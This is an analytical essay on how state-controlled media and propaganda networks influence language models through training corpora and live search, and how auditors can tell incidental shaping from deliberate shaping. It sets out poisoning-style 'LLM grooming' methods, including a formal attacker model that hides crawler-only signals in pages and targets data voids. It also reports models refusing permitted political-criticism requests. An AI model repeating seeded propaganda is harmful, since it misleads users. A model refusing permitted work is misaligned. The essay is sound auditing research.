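# Incidental and deliberate state influence on what AI models believe, and how to tell them apart

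## How web text reaches a model's answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a training corpus, a body of text collected mostly from the web. Governments write some of that text, script or curate more of it through the press, and suppress some of what their critics would have added. All of this can affect what the models write. Sometimes the effect is a by-product of a government controlling its press for reasons unrelated to AI. A person or agency may also publish material so that models will absorb and repeat it, and the results can look the same from outside.

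*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes a case of state influence that could be incidental or deliberate. The team asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, once in Chinese and once in English. They translated each pair of answers into one language, removed the labels, and asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, no more often than chance. The team found the same pattern in the newest models available when the paper appeared.

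Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional", though they worry that states could come to use the same path on purpose. The 75.3% figure can't be used to tell whether the influence was deliberate, because a press writing for its own readers and a campaign writing for machines would both leave favourable Chinese text for a model to learn from. To distinguish them, an auditor has to know how text gets from a website into an answer. This can happen through training or live search, and each leaves different evidence.

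### From a news article to a trained model

After a news site publishes an article, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, first has to find it. Most sites have a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers may visit, though crawlers can ignore it. The file often links to a sitemap, a directory of the site's pages that lets a crawler copy the whole site quickly. Common Crawl's crawler saves a page's raw HTML and does not run JavaScript, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, a 2026 audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. If the article appears only after a browser has run a script, Common Crawl's archive gets a page without the article's text, and the article goes no further by this route.

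Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, released about once a month in batches of roughly 2 billion pages. It is the main source of text for open training corpora. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb. Large developers also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

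The next step is text extraction, in which software reduces the saved page to plain text and removes menus, navigation and boilerplate. Graf and colleagues found that reader comments usually remain alongside the article, while automated advertisements do not, because their content never appears in the scraped text.

Developers then remove duplicates, and how widely they search makes a large difference. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls, so an article that stays online for years can enter the corpus many times. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would have left 58 million.

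The filters come after that. Graf and colleagues worked with those of Dolma 3, which are public:

- Simple rules discard pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition.
- A language filter keeps a page only if a classifier puts the probability that it is English above 0.65 and the page contains at least two very common English words.
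- A quality classifier scores what is left, and the page stays if its score clears a threshold set for its topic.

These filters remove most pages. But apart from the blocklist, none of them depends on who published an article, and none checks whether it is true. A well-edited article from a ministry can therefore pass as easily as one from an independent newspaper.

During pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens more probable. Each document shifts the weights slightly rather than being stored as a file, and a phrase that recurs across thousands of documents shifts them repeatedly in the same direction. Answers in a given language draw most heavily on text in that language, so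 the language of a question can affect the answer.

Tuning turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic's *model training notice* describes human reviewers who rate alternative answers for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and further fine-tuning on examples of good output. Tuning can weaken or mask a leaning that came from the corpus. It can also introduce one, since the people who write the examples and rate the answers have leanings too. So an auditor who finds a slant in a finished chatbot can't assume it came from web text.

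### Live search, and what blocking a site achieves

The second route is retrieval. A chatbot with web search sends a query, fetches pages, adds their text to the user's question, and answers from both. The model's weights don't change. When Li and colleagues asked about territorial disputes and supplied a country's state media as the fetched text, the answers moved toward that country's claims.

Retrieval is also much faster than training. An article published in the morning can be retrieved for an answer that afternoon, but it can't affect answers through training until the next model is released. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that crawling ended around May 2026 for a model that reached the European market on 3 September.

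Developers use different crawlers for training and search. OpenAI collects training text with GPTBot and pages for search with OAI-SearchBot, and a site owner can admit one and refuse the other. Anthropic has three bots: ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search, and Claude-User for fetching pages in response to a user's request (Search Engine Roundtable, *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs*, 2026). But if a site admits both of OpenAI's crawlers, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the site owner can't always tell from the logs what the text was for.

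Suppose a developer decides the news site is a propaganda outlet and blocks its domain. In retrieval this works at once, because the chatbot no longer fetches the site's pages. In training, the block keeps the site out of future crawls, but the article has already altered the existing model's weights. The same is true when site owners block crawlers themselves. Anthropic tells them that refusing ClaudeBot signals that a site's "future materials" should stay out of training. OpenAI's search takes about 24 hours to adjust to a changed robots.txt file, but changing the file doesn't alter a model that has already been trained. Old releases of Common Crawl still contain the article, and other sites may have reprinted it. Live search can also find those reprints, so blocking the domain may not stop the text from influencing answers.

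Once harmful text is in a model's weights, more tuning can often change particular answers. Undoing the text's influence is harder, and DFRLab's claim that the only fix is a full retraining is closer to the truth there. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the effect of specific training text without damaging the model. They add that a company could close the gap between Chinese and English answers by heavy tuning, or by quietly translating every question, but they regard that as removing a visible symptom.

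### Model belief, in working terms

Much of the argument about state influence concerns what models "believe", so the word needs a definition that an auditor can test. Here, a model belief is a claim or leaning that a model expresses consistently when questions are reworded and web search is off. This definition describes a pattern in the model's output and doesn't require that the model has a mind or holds anything to be true in the way a person does.

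Switching search off ensures that the answer doesn't come from a page the model has just fetched. Rewording the question guards against accidents, since chatbots generate text with some randomness and a loaded question can produce a loaded reply. One screenshot of a bad answer meets neither condition. The definition also has to apply to each language separately. In the opening case, the leaning was stronger in Chinese than in English, and a single average score for the model would have hidden the difference.

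In a memorisation test, an auditor gives a model the start of a known text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Success is good evidence that the text was in the training corpus but weak evidence of belief, because a model that can recite an article may still contradict it when asked a plain question on the subject.

Graf and colleagues come close to measuring belief in this sense. They trained small models on corpora to which they had added text favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. Then they took sentences favouring the promoted company, swapped the two names, and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. They averaged the results over 20 pairs of sentences that they had kept out of the training text, so recitation can't explain a high score. The method is limited because it needs access to the model's probabilities and tests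 a preference between two ready-made sentences, which may not match what the model would write in its own answer.

### Who can check, and what they can see

University researchers do much of this auditing. Watchdogs such as DFRLab and NewsGuard and government agencies such as VIGINUM, the French body that tracks foreign interference online, also do some. Developers check their own models. What each group can establish depends mostly on how much of the system it can access.

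Auditors can search an open corpus directly. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long runs of words with known state-coordinated news, meaning text that a government scripted or curated. Li and colleagues matched page addresses in FineWeb against a list of state outlets. Anyone can also query Common Crawl itself. Such searches show that a text was available for training, but not that a particular commercial model learned from it, because developers filter the public crawls again before training and seldom publish the result.

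When a model has open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters, an auditor can read off its probabilities, or train it further on chosen documents and watch its answers change, as Waight and colleagues did with Meta's Llama 2. Memorisation tests work best on a base model, one that has been through pretraining but not the later tuning, and few large base models are public. DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data end in December 2023, so that model can't be used to study text published since. Open weights usually come without the corpus, and the auditor has to infer what the model was trained on.

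Outsiders can reach the most widely used models only through the chatbot or a paid programming interface. They can vary the wording and language of their questions, and compare answers with search on and off where the product allows it. They can also do some memorisation testing. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases and counted how often the models produced the rest. Such tests can establish that a model has a leaning, but they can't identify the documents that caused it.

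Only developers have the crawl records, the filtered corpus and the training code. In principle, they could run the cleanest test, which is to train one model with a suspect set of documents and another without it. Waight and colleagues say that training many models from scratch on different mixes of data is prohibitively expensive, and outsiders couldn't do it with a commercial corpus even if they had the money.

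### The EU's training-content summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format and cites fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is one example.

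| Subject | What the template asks for | What OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name of each, with a link | Common Crawl, without saying which crawls |
| Sites the developer crawled | Domain names, for the top 10% by amount of content | Types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" |
| Amount of text | One of three broad ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
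| Languages | A description, with a focus on EU official languages | Multilingual with "strong English coverage"; no shares |
| Text written by other models | The names of those models | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialised models |
| Pages fetched by live search | Nothing, unless the model learns from them | Nothing |

OpenAI is typical in this respect. The AI Accountability Lab, a group at Trinity College Dublin that grades the summaries, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. Most also did not say which version of Common Crawl they had used. This makes auditing harder, because anyone who knew the version could open the same crawl and look for a suspect site.

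Even full compliance would leave large gaps. The list of domains covers only what the developer crawled itself. Common Crawl falls under a separate heading, where the developer has to give the dataset's name but no domains, so a site that reached the model that way need never appear. A small site can also fall below the 10% cutoff. The Commission does not require the exact mix of sources, so nobody could work out from a summary how much of a model's Chinese-language text came from the state press. The template also does not cover how developers select data for quality. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, makes a similar objection to disclosure rules of this type, arguing that a list of contents leaves out the practices and reasoning that shaped the dataset. An article could also influence GPT-6 Astra through text written by an older model that had learned from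 it. The template has a row for such text, but no list of websites would record the article's influence.

The Commission designed the summaries mainly for copyright holders and people with data-protection claims, with researchers further down its list of beneficiaries. They are poor tools for tracing propaganda, but they are becoming more common. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative get the best grades. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

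The EU's AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, can see more than the public can. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It is doubtful that the Office will use these powers to trace sources. Under the Commission's notice, its supervision of the summaries will not include checking whether a model's training included specific content. The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU's technology commissioner named cybersecurity, safety and copyright to Euractiv as subjects of the requests.

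## What counts as incidental and what counts as deliberate

People who call a campaign to influence AI "deliberate" may mean that a government ordered it, that many sites published the same text in step, that the publisher hid its identity, or that nobody expected human readers. Any of these can be true while the others are false. An auditor can split the word into five questions:

- Is a state responsible for the text?
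- Did someone coordinate its publication?
- Does the publisher hide where it comes from?
- Were machines the intended readers, and if so, which machines?
- Was the target a training corpus or live search?

### How the answers come apart

DFRLab looked for articles from several state-linked operations in Common Crawl, then ran memorisation tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base. One article, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, promoted a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine in January 2023. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model continued it almost word for word. RT publishes under its own name, and nothing in the audit suggests that it wrote the article for machines. DFRLab also tested text from RRN, a site run by the covert Russian operation Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 RRN pages, but the model reproduced none of the text DFRLab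 tried. This doesn't prove that RRN was missing from the training corpus, since models memorise only some of the text they are trained on.

Glassbridge is Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that redistribute state media under other guises. The firms coordinate and disguise their work, but their news pages load text through JavaScript, so Common Crawl archived the pages without it. This is some evidence that the pages weren't built to get into training corpora, though the builders may just have been careless. The same sites also carried paid press releases in plain HTML. Llama reproduced one of these almost verbatim, a Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announcement of a documentary about the Iraq War.

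Someone writing for machines may also do so on a page they don't own. Graf and colleagues describe an attacker who automates comments on other people's websites, intending them for crawlers and eventually language models. A newspaper that hosts such comments may know nothing about the scheme. An auditor therefore has to consider the intentions of whoever placed the text.

International law also separates responsibility from purpose. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted articles on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. The act must be attributable to the state and must breach one of its obligations. According to the commission's commentary, only the act matters, "independently of any intention", unless the obligation requires a particular state of mind. A lawyer could therefore attribute a propaganda site to a government without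 showing that any official had thought about language models. A private enthusiast could also write text aimed at models with no government involved.

It is often impossible to tell from a page whether it was aimed at training or live search, because the same page can serve both. The site's crawler rules reveal the owner's preference only if they differ for the two uses, for example by allowing a company's search crawler and blocking its training crawler. An owner who allows both may have no preference.

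### Aiming at an effect, foreseeing it, and keeping it

Suppose a ministry writes for newspaper readers and a language model also learns from the text. Whether the ministry shaped the model deliberately depends on what its officials were trying to do. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harm a person intends from harm they only foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with a terror bomber, who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, and a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. If the civilians all escaped, the terror bomber's plan would fail, but the tactical bomber's would still succeed.

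The same test works for the ministry. If every AI developer discarded its articles tomorrow and the officials would still consider their programme a success as long as newspaper readers saw the articles, the influence on models is a side effect, even if it was certain to happen. That doesn't excuse it, because defenders of the doctrine also ask whether the benefit was large enough to justify the harm and whether the person tried to keep the harm small.

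Criminal lawyers draw a similar line between purpose and knowledge. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, a person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a children's rights advocate who blows up a factory that uses child labour. The advocate is practically certain that the night guard will die but would prefer not to hurt him, and so kills him knowingly but not purposely. Recklessness, the next level down, means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A government that had heard models might be learning from its press, and didn't care, would be close to reckless.

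The code also treats a conditional purpose as a purpose. By analogy, a publisher who formats pages for AI crawlers in case a developer uses those pages is targeting models, even if no developer ever does.

Side effects can be hard to separate from aims. One reason is what philosophers call the problem of closeness, where some effects are so tightly bound to a person's means that calling them unintended seems artificial. Suppose officials want everyone who looks up a border dispute to find their government's version. They never mention chatbots, but many people now look things up by asking one. It's hard to say whether influencing chatbots is part of the officials' aim or a side effect, and philosophers haven't agreed on where to draw the line.

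The auditor's own judgement is another source of error. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. An auditor who dislikes a government may therefore see its influence as deliberate when they would call the same influence by a friendlier government accidental. One way to check for this bias is to consider whether the same evidence would suggest intent if the publisher were harmless. For example, Waight and colleagues found signs that public-health messages about vaccine schedules also influence models, and few people would suspect health ministries of planning that.

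Neither double effect nor the criminal law deals much with a practice that nobody designed for an effect but that survives because of it, but philosophers of biology have a theory for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives Larry Wright's formula: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, but noses aren't there because they hold up glasses, so holding up glasses isn't their function. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others tied the "because" to natural selection, so that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. A trait can last because of a different effect from the one that first spread it. Feathers may have spread through mating displays, become useful for warmth, and lasted because they helped with flight.

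Officials likewise renew some programmes and cut others. If a ministry keeps funding a foreign-language news site because chatbots quote it, influencing chatbots has become part of the site's purpose, whatever its founders wanted. Evidence of this would be in budget reviews and performance targets. Critics of this kind of theory object that it leaves unclear when a trait gains or loses a function. Peter Godfrey-Smith answers by looking at the recent history of selection, which in a ministry would mean the last few budget rounds.

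The analogy with natural selection has a limit, because budget officials can have intentions. Officials who keep a programme for its effect on models intend that effect in the ordinary sense. But if they reward the site for its traffic, and much of that traffic comes from crawlers, the site would grow because machines read it, even though nobody had tried to influence a model.

### Six hard cases

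China's Publicity Department scripts articles for party and commercial newspapers, and text from those scripts appears in open training corpora. The scripts are covert state propaganda, since the state coordinates publication and readers of a commercial paper may not know who wrote the articles. But their intended audience is newspaper readers. The department controlled the press deliberately, but its influence on models is incidental unless evidence appears that it also had them in mind. The secrecy suggests that the department wanted to mislead people, but it isn't evidence that the department meant to influence models.

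State influence can also grow when a government changes nothing. State outlets often have no paywall, partly because they don't depend on readers for money, while independent newspapers increasingly block crawlers or, like the *New York Times*, sue AI companies. The state's share of the text that crawlers can collect then rises because of decisions by newspapers and developers. This influence too is incidental, but it would be deliberate if the state outlet had dropped a paywall, or opened its archive to AI crawlers, so that models would learn from it.

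A government that accepts that its scripted news influences AI models, and keeps scripting it, may now be shaping those models knowingly. Ignorance is becoming harder to claim because Waight and colleagues published their findings in *Nature*, where any ministry can read them. But the government still isn't shaping models on purpose if it would run the same press in a world without AI. To find evidence of purpose, an auditor should look for changes made after the government learned of the effect, such as publishing in new languages that few of the outlet's readers speak, or a budget line that mentions chatbots. Under an International Law Commission rule, private conduct becomes a state's own if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it, but attributing an act to a state doesn't establish the act's purpose.

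A spam network that began by targeting search engines is harder to classify. Search-engine optimisation, which means making pages rank higher in search results, dates from the 1990s. The Pravda network is a group of automated pro-Russian news sites. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a study by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that works on disinformation, cites earlier evidence that the network used search-engine optimisation. Whether its operators had models in mind from the start is disputed. If a network started purely as search spam, its pages were written for search-engine crawlers from the first day, but its operators wanted human visitors. Any early effect on language models was incidental. If the operators later noticed chatbots repeating their pages and expanded the network for that reason, the influence became deliberate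 at that point.

Live search makes this case even harder to classify. A chatbot that relies on a search engine's results will find whatever ranks well there, so ordinary search optimisation also reaches chatbots. Evidence of optimisation therefore can't show that the operators were targeting them.

A contractor paid by volume has reason to copy, translate and repost as much text as it can, and may not care who reads it. The result is a mass of repetitive text that looks made for a training corpus. The official who signed the contract may want impressive numbers for a superior, or may have chosen volume because more copies mean more training text. In the second case the influence is deliberate, even if nobody told the contractor. The websites could look identical either way, so the auditor needs the contract or the correspondence behind it.

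Payment alone may not make a state legally responsible for a contractor's work. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a private group's conduct counts as the state's if the group acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. The Commission cites an International Court of Justice ruling that held the United States responsible for its own support of the Nicaraguan contras but not for everything they did, because general dependence and support were not enough. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser standard of "overall control", but even that required more than financing and equipment.

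The last case is a government that hires a firm to influence chatbot answers and files the contract in a public register. The contract states the purpose, so this is deliberate shaping, even though nobody hid anything and everything the firm publishes might be true. The contract doesn't show that the work succeeded, and a phrase such as "influence chatbot answers" doesn't specify whether the firm would target training data or live search.

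Public statements are usually less clear than a contract. The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, who told a local conference that the more diverse such information is, "the more it influences the training and the future AI". This shows only that Dougan believed the text would affect models. An auditor would also need evidence that he published text for that reason to show purpose, and further evidence to show that a government was involved.

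### What each definition would require an auditor to prove

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for seeding the web with text meant to make language models repeat a narrative. It notes that ordinary web designers also try to make their pages more visible to machines, but argues that LLM grooming differs in its "malign intent" to make AI systems more likely to reproduce a certain narrative or worldview. An auditor would have to prove both that the publisher was targeting models and that its intent was malign.

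Server logs and contracts can't establish whether influence is "malign". A tourism ministry that wants chatbots to recommend its beaches could use the same techniques as a defence ministry that wants them to repeat its account of a war. Calling only one of these efforts grooming is a judgement about the message, and people on opposite sides of the war would judge differently.

The group also considered two other motives for the Pravda network. One was to saturate the internet with pro-Russian claims so that more people, and more secondary sources such as Wikipedia, would come across them. The other was to show people the same claim in several places, since repetition makes a claim seem truer. The group treats the three motives as compatible, which seems right, so an auditor needs to show only that influencing models was one of the aims. But publishing in high volume serves all three, so volume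 alone isn't enough evidence that models were a target.

Waight and colleagues avoid the question of motive. They liken the mechanism they study to data poisoning, the planting of harmful text in a training corpus, but say that it "does not necessarily require intent". An auditor must then show that the corpus contains text a state scripted or curated, and that the model's answers would have been different without it. The auditor would not need evidence of motive, such as a leaked memo, to show this, but would still not know whether the influence was incidental or deliberate.

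Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, define grooming by the attacker's objective. Their subject is deceptive web design, such as cookie banners that push people into accepting tracking. In their model the attacker alters a page so that it looks almost the same to a person, with a visible difference no larger than a small limit ε, but carries a signal for software, such as invisible text. The attacker then ties each altered page w to a query a(w) in a data void, a subject on which little reliable material exists. The aim is to choose the set of pages G and their queries so as to maximise this sum:

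Σ Pr[w is crawled | a(w)], over all pages w in G

Each term is the probability that a crawler collects the page, given the query it is tied to. Data voids help the attacker because the page has less competition there. Under a separate definition for models already in use, the attacker wants the model to accept or repeat the hidden content with at least a chosen probability δ, without a human reviewer noticing anything wrong.

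The formal version separates training from live use, which the American Sunlight Project's definition doesn't do. But it fits state propaganda less well, because it requires a page to look harmless to people while carrying something extra for machines, and an article praising a government states its message openly. The sum also counts every crawled page, including pages that a developer's filters remove.

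The objective is also hard to prove. Shi and colleagues suggest publishing harmless test pages on their own domains, some tied to data voids and some not, and counting crawler visits in the server logs. This could show whether the tactic gets pages crawled, but not whether a particular publisher was using it. An auditor can't infer the objective from a publisher's choice of subjects either, because a search spammer who wants human visitors also prefers subjects with little competition.

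Developers can sometimes act without settling whether an influence is incidental or deliberate. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, gives two reasons for filtering Russian-language training text. One is the suspicion that the Pravda network was flooding the web to get into training data. The other is that Russian law suppresses alternatives to the state's view on some topics, so the text doesn't reflect "organic societal consensus". The second reason would justify the filter even if nobody in Russia had ever tried to influence a model.

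Intent matters more for predicting what happens next. A publisher trying to get into training corpora has a reason to change domains or formats when developers block it. Blocking a newspaper written for its own subscribers is likely to keep working, because the newspaper has no reason to evade the block.

### Working definitions

From here on, the terms have these meanings:

- Deliberate shaping is influence that someone seeks by publishing, placing or formatting text so that models will absorb or repeat it. Influencing models must be one of the aims of whoever publishes or commissions the text, but it need not be the only one. Keeping text free to crawl for this purpose counts, and so does deleting text to keep models from learning it. The text need not be false, secret or the work of a state. An attempt that fails is still deliberate, though it has shaped nothing.
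- Incidental shaping is influence on a model that is a by-product of something a state does for other reasons. It remains incidental if officials foresee it, and even if they are certain of it. It becomes deliberate once the effect on models is one of their reasons for starting, changing or continuing the practice.
- LLM grooming is the American Sunlight Project's term, and appears only where a source uses it.

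Calling influence "incidental" is a claim about the publisher's motive, just as calling it "deliberate" is, so an auditor needs evidence for either label. When the evidence doesn't show what the publisher wanted, the purpose is unknown.

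## How a state-controlled press shapes models without aiming at them

A government that controls its press for domestic reasons can change a training corpus by adding text, removing text, or leaving its own text easier to collect than other people's, even if its officials have never heard of language models.

### Adding, removing and staying open

Waight and colleagues used 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that showed signs of scripting by the Communist Party's Publicity Department. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and distributes approved news. Other sites copy these articles, and other writers reuse their stock phrases, so the wording can enter a corpus from pages the department had nothing to do with.

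Censorship is hard to measure because it removes text. An auditor can count the articles that praise a leader, but not the ones a censor deleted or a journalist chose not to write. Suppose a corpus would have held 60 favourable pages about a leader and 40 critical ones. Deleting 30 of the critical pages raises the favourable share from 60% to 86%, even though the number of favourable pages stays the same.

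Researchers can estimate what is missing by comparing a censored source with an uncensored one. In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, who later worked on the *Nature* paper, compared Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. They trained word embeddings on each. Embeddings, which developers relied on before large language models, represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words such as "democracy" had different associations depending on the encyclopedia. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), a paper on internet controls, reports that developers have increasingly used Baidu Baike's text to build Chinese apps. People who use those apps may therefore encounter the effects of censorship without knowing it.

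Speech laws may also lead a model to refuse requests. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism, such as protest flyers. Half the requests concerned countries with restrictive speech laws and half concerned freer countries. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a *Fortune* article, reports average refusal rates of 34% for the restrictive countries and 14% for the others, although the testers were in Australia. Some refusals cited laws against insulting a monarch. Two of the models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused nothing, so training on the web doesn't make such refusals inevitable. The refusals may come from tuning, or from what a model has learned about foreign law, rather than from a slanted press.

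Independent publishers, meanwhile, have been closing their sites to AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of sites known for misinformation, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites barring any AI crawler had risen quickly, from only 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred CCBot, the crawler that collects pages for Common Crawl.

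The study didn't examine state media as a group, and many state outlets aren't misinformation sites. But state outlets have less reason than subscription newspapers to block crawlers.

### Scripted wording in training data

Waight and colleagues ran six studies, which follow state-coordinated text from an open corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. They began with the Chinese part of CulturaX, which has about 189 million documents. To find copied text, they broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences and measured how many it shared with a known state article. Their measure was cosine similarity. If no sequence repeats within a document, it equals

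shared sequences / √(n₁ × n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sequences in the two documents. Two documents with 100 sequences each and 20 in common would score 0.2, which was the team's threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged 85.6% of them to involve copying, and the other 94.8%, so coincidence explains few of the matches.

The team matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, to state-coordinated news. The rate was about the same for documents that mention football or the weather. It was higher for political subjects, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on which leader or institution the documents mentioned.

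The matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to 1. That ratio can exaggerate the difference, because CulturaX's developers removed duplicates, so a Wikipedia article may survive only as a copy on another site. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text instead of its web address, the ratio was 12 to 1.

Only about 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain. The ten sites with the most matches include several that belong to the party or the state, but also a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Auditors or developers who used only the addresses of state outlets to find or filter out this text would therefore miss most of it.

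Most of the matched pages share passages with a state article but don't reprint it whole. The team thinks crawlers collected some of this text from newspapers that had to carry the scripts, but that a more common cause was probably the spread of standard official phrasing across the Chinese internet, which can happen without coordination. The 3.1 million figure is better read as a measure of how far the state's wording has spread than as a count of planted articles.

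An open corpus can't show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, so the team tested what the companies' models had memorised. They had the models complete 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated news and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text, and counted near-copies as memorised. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

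These results are good evidence that the wording was in the training data, but weaker evidence that particular articles were, because many of the phrases are slogans. A model could have learned the call to enhance the "Four Consciousnesses" and achieve the "Two Upholds", for example, from many different official pages. The team therefore also tested three-sentence passages picked at random from widely reprinted scripted articles. They expected models to complete few of these passages and treated any success as a sign that the articles themselves were in the training data. They report that this test supported their conclusion.

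*Memorization Evidence*, an online follow-up by the same team, repeats the phrase test on ten newer models. Newer and larger models completed more of the phrases, but the team had also changed the procedure. Only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, and they could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring software looked for the closest match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers had more chances to match. Some of the increase may come from these changes. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones within a single model is safer, because the procedure is the same for both.

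### What happens when a model trains on scripted news

To see whether such text changes answers, the team gave extra training to Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 Chinese documents:

- One learned from scripted news.
- One learned from unscripted news in the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length.
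- One learned from random Chinese web pages in CulturaX, after the team had removed those that resembled state-coordinated news.

Each version then had the same short tuning, mostly in English, so it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had the tuning but no extra Chinese text. When asked in Chinese, the model retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect.

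When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on random web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The versions differed less clearly on other questions. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the version trained on random web pages also answered yes and described the country as having a multi-party system.

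The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese and therefore some tokens. English answers shifted too, though less. A newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results.

This experiment shows that scripted news can cause a slant, but the size of the effect doesn't transfer to commercial models. The last text a model trains on influences it most, and here the scripted news came near the end, whereas in a commercial corpus it would be mixed with everything else. Tuning also matters, since the effect shrank when the team translated the tuning examples into Chinese.

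### The same questions in Chinese and English

In the team's fourth study, human raters compared Chinese and English answers and preferred the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time. The study covered 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries and their leaders. A larger version used 828 questions and a language model as the judge. The judge rated the Chinese answer about China more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. In both families, the percentage was higher for the more capable model.

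Researchers' questions may differ from the ones people really ask, so the fifth study used 822 real ChatGPT requests and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It found the same pattern. In a sample of 98 ChatGPT conversations that raised Chinese politics, people asked for a piece of writing in 46, often a school essay or a document for work, and sought an answer in only 29. Slanted text can therefore reach other readers with no sign that a chatbot wrote it.

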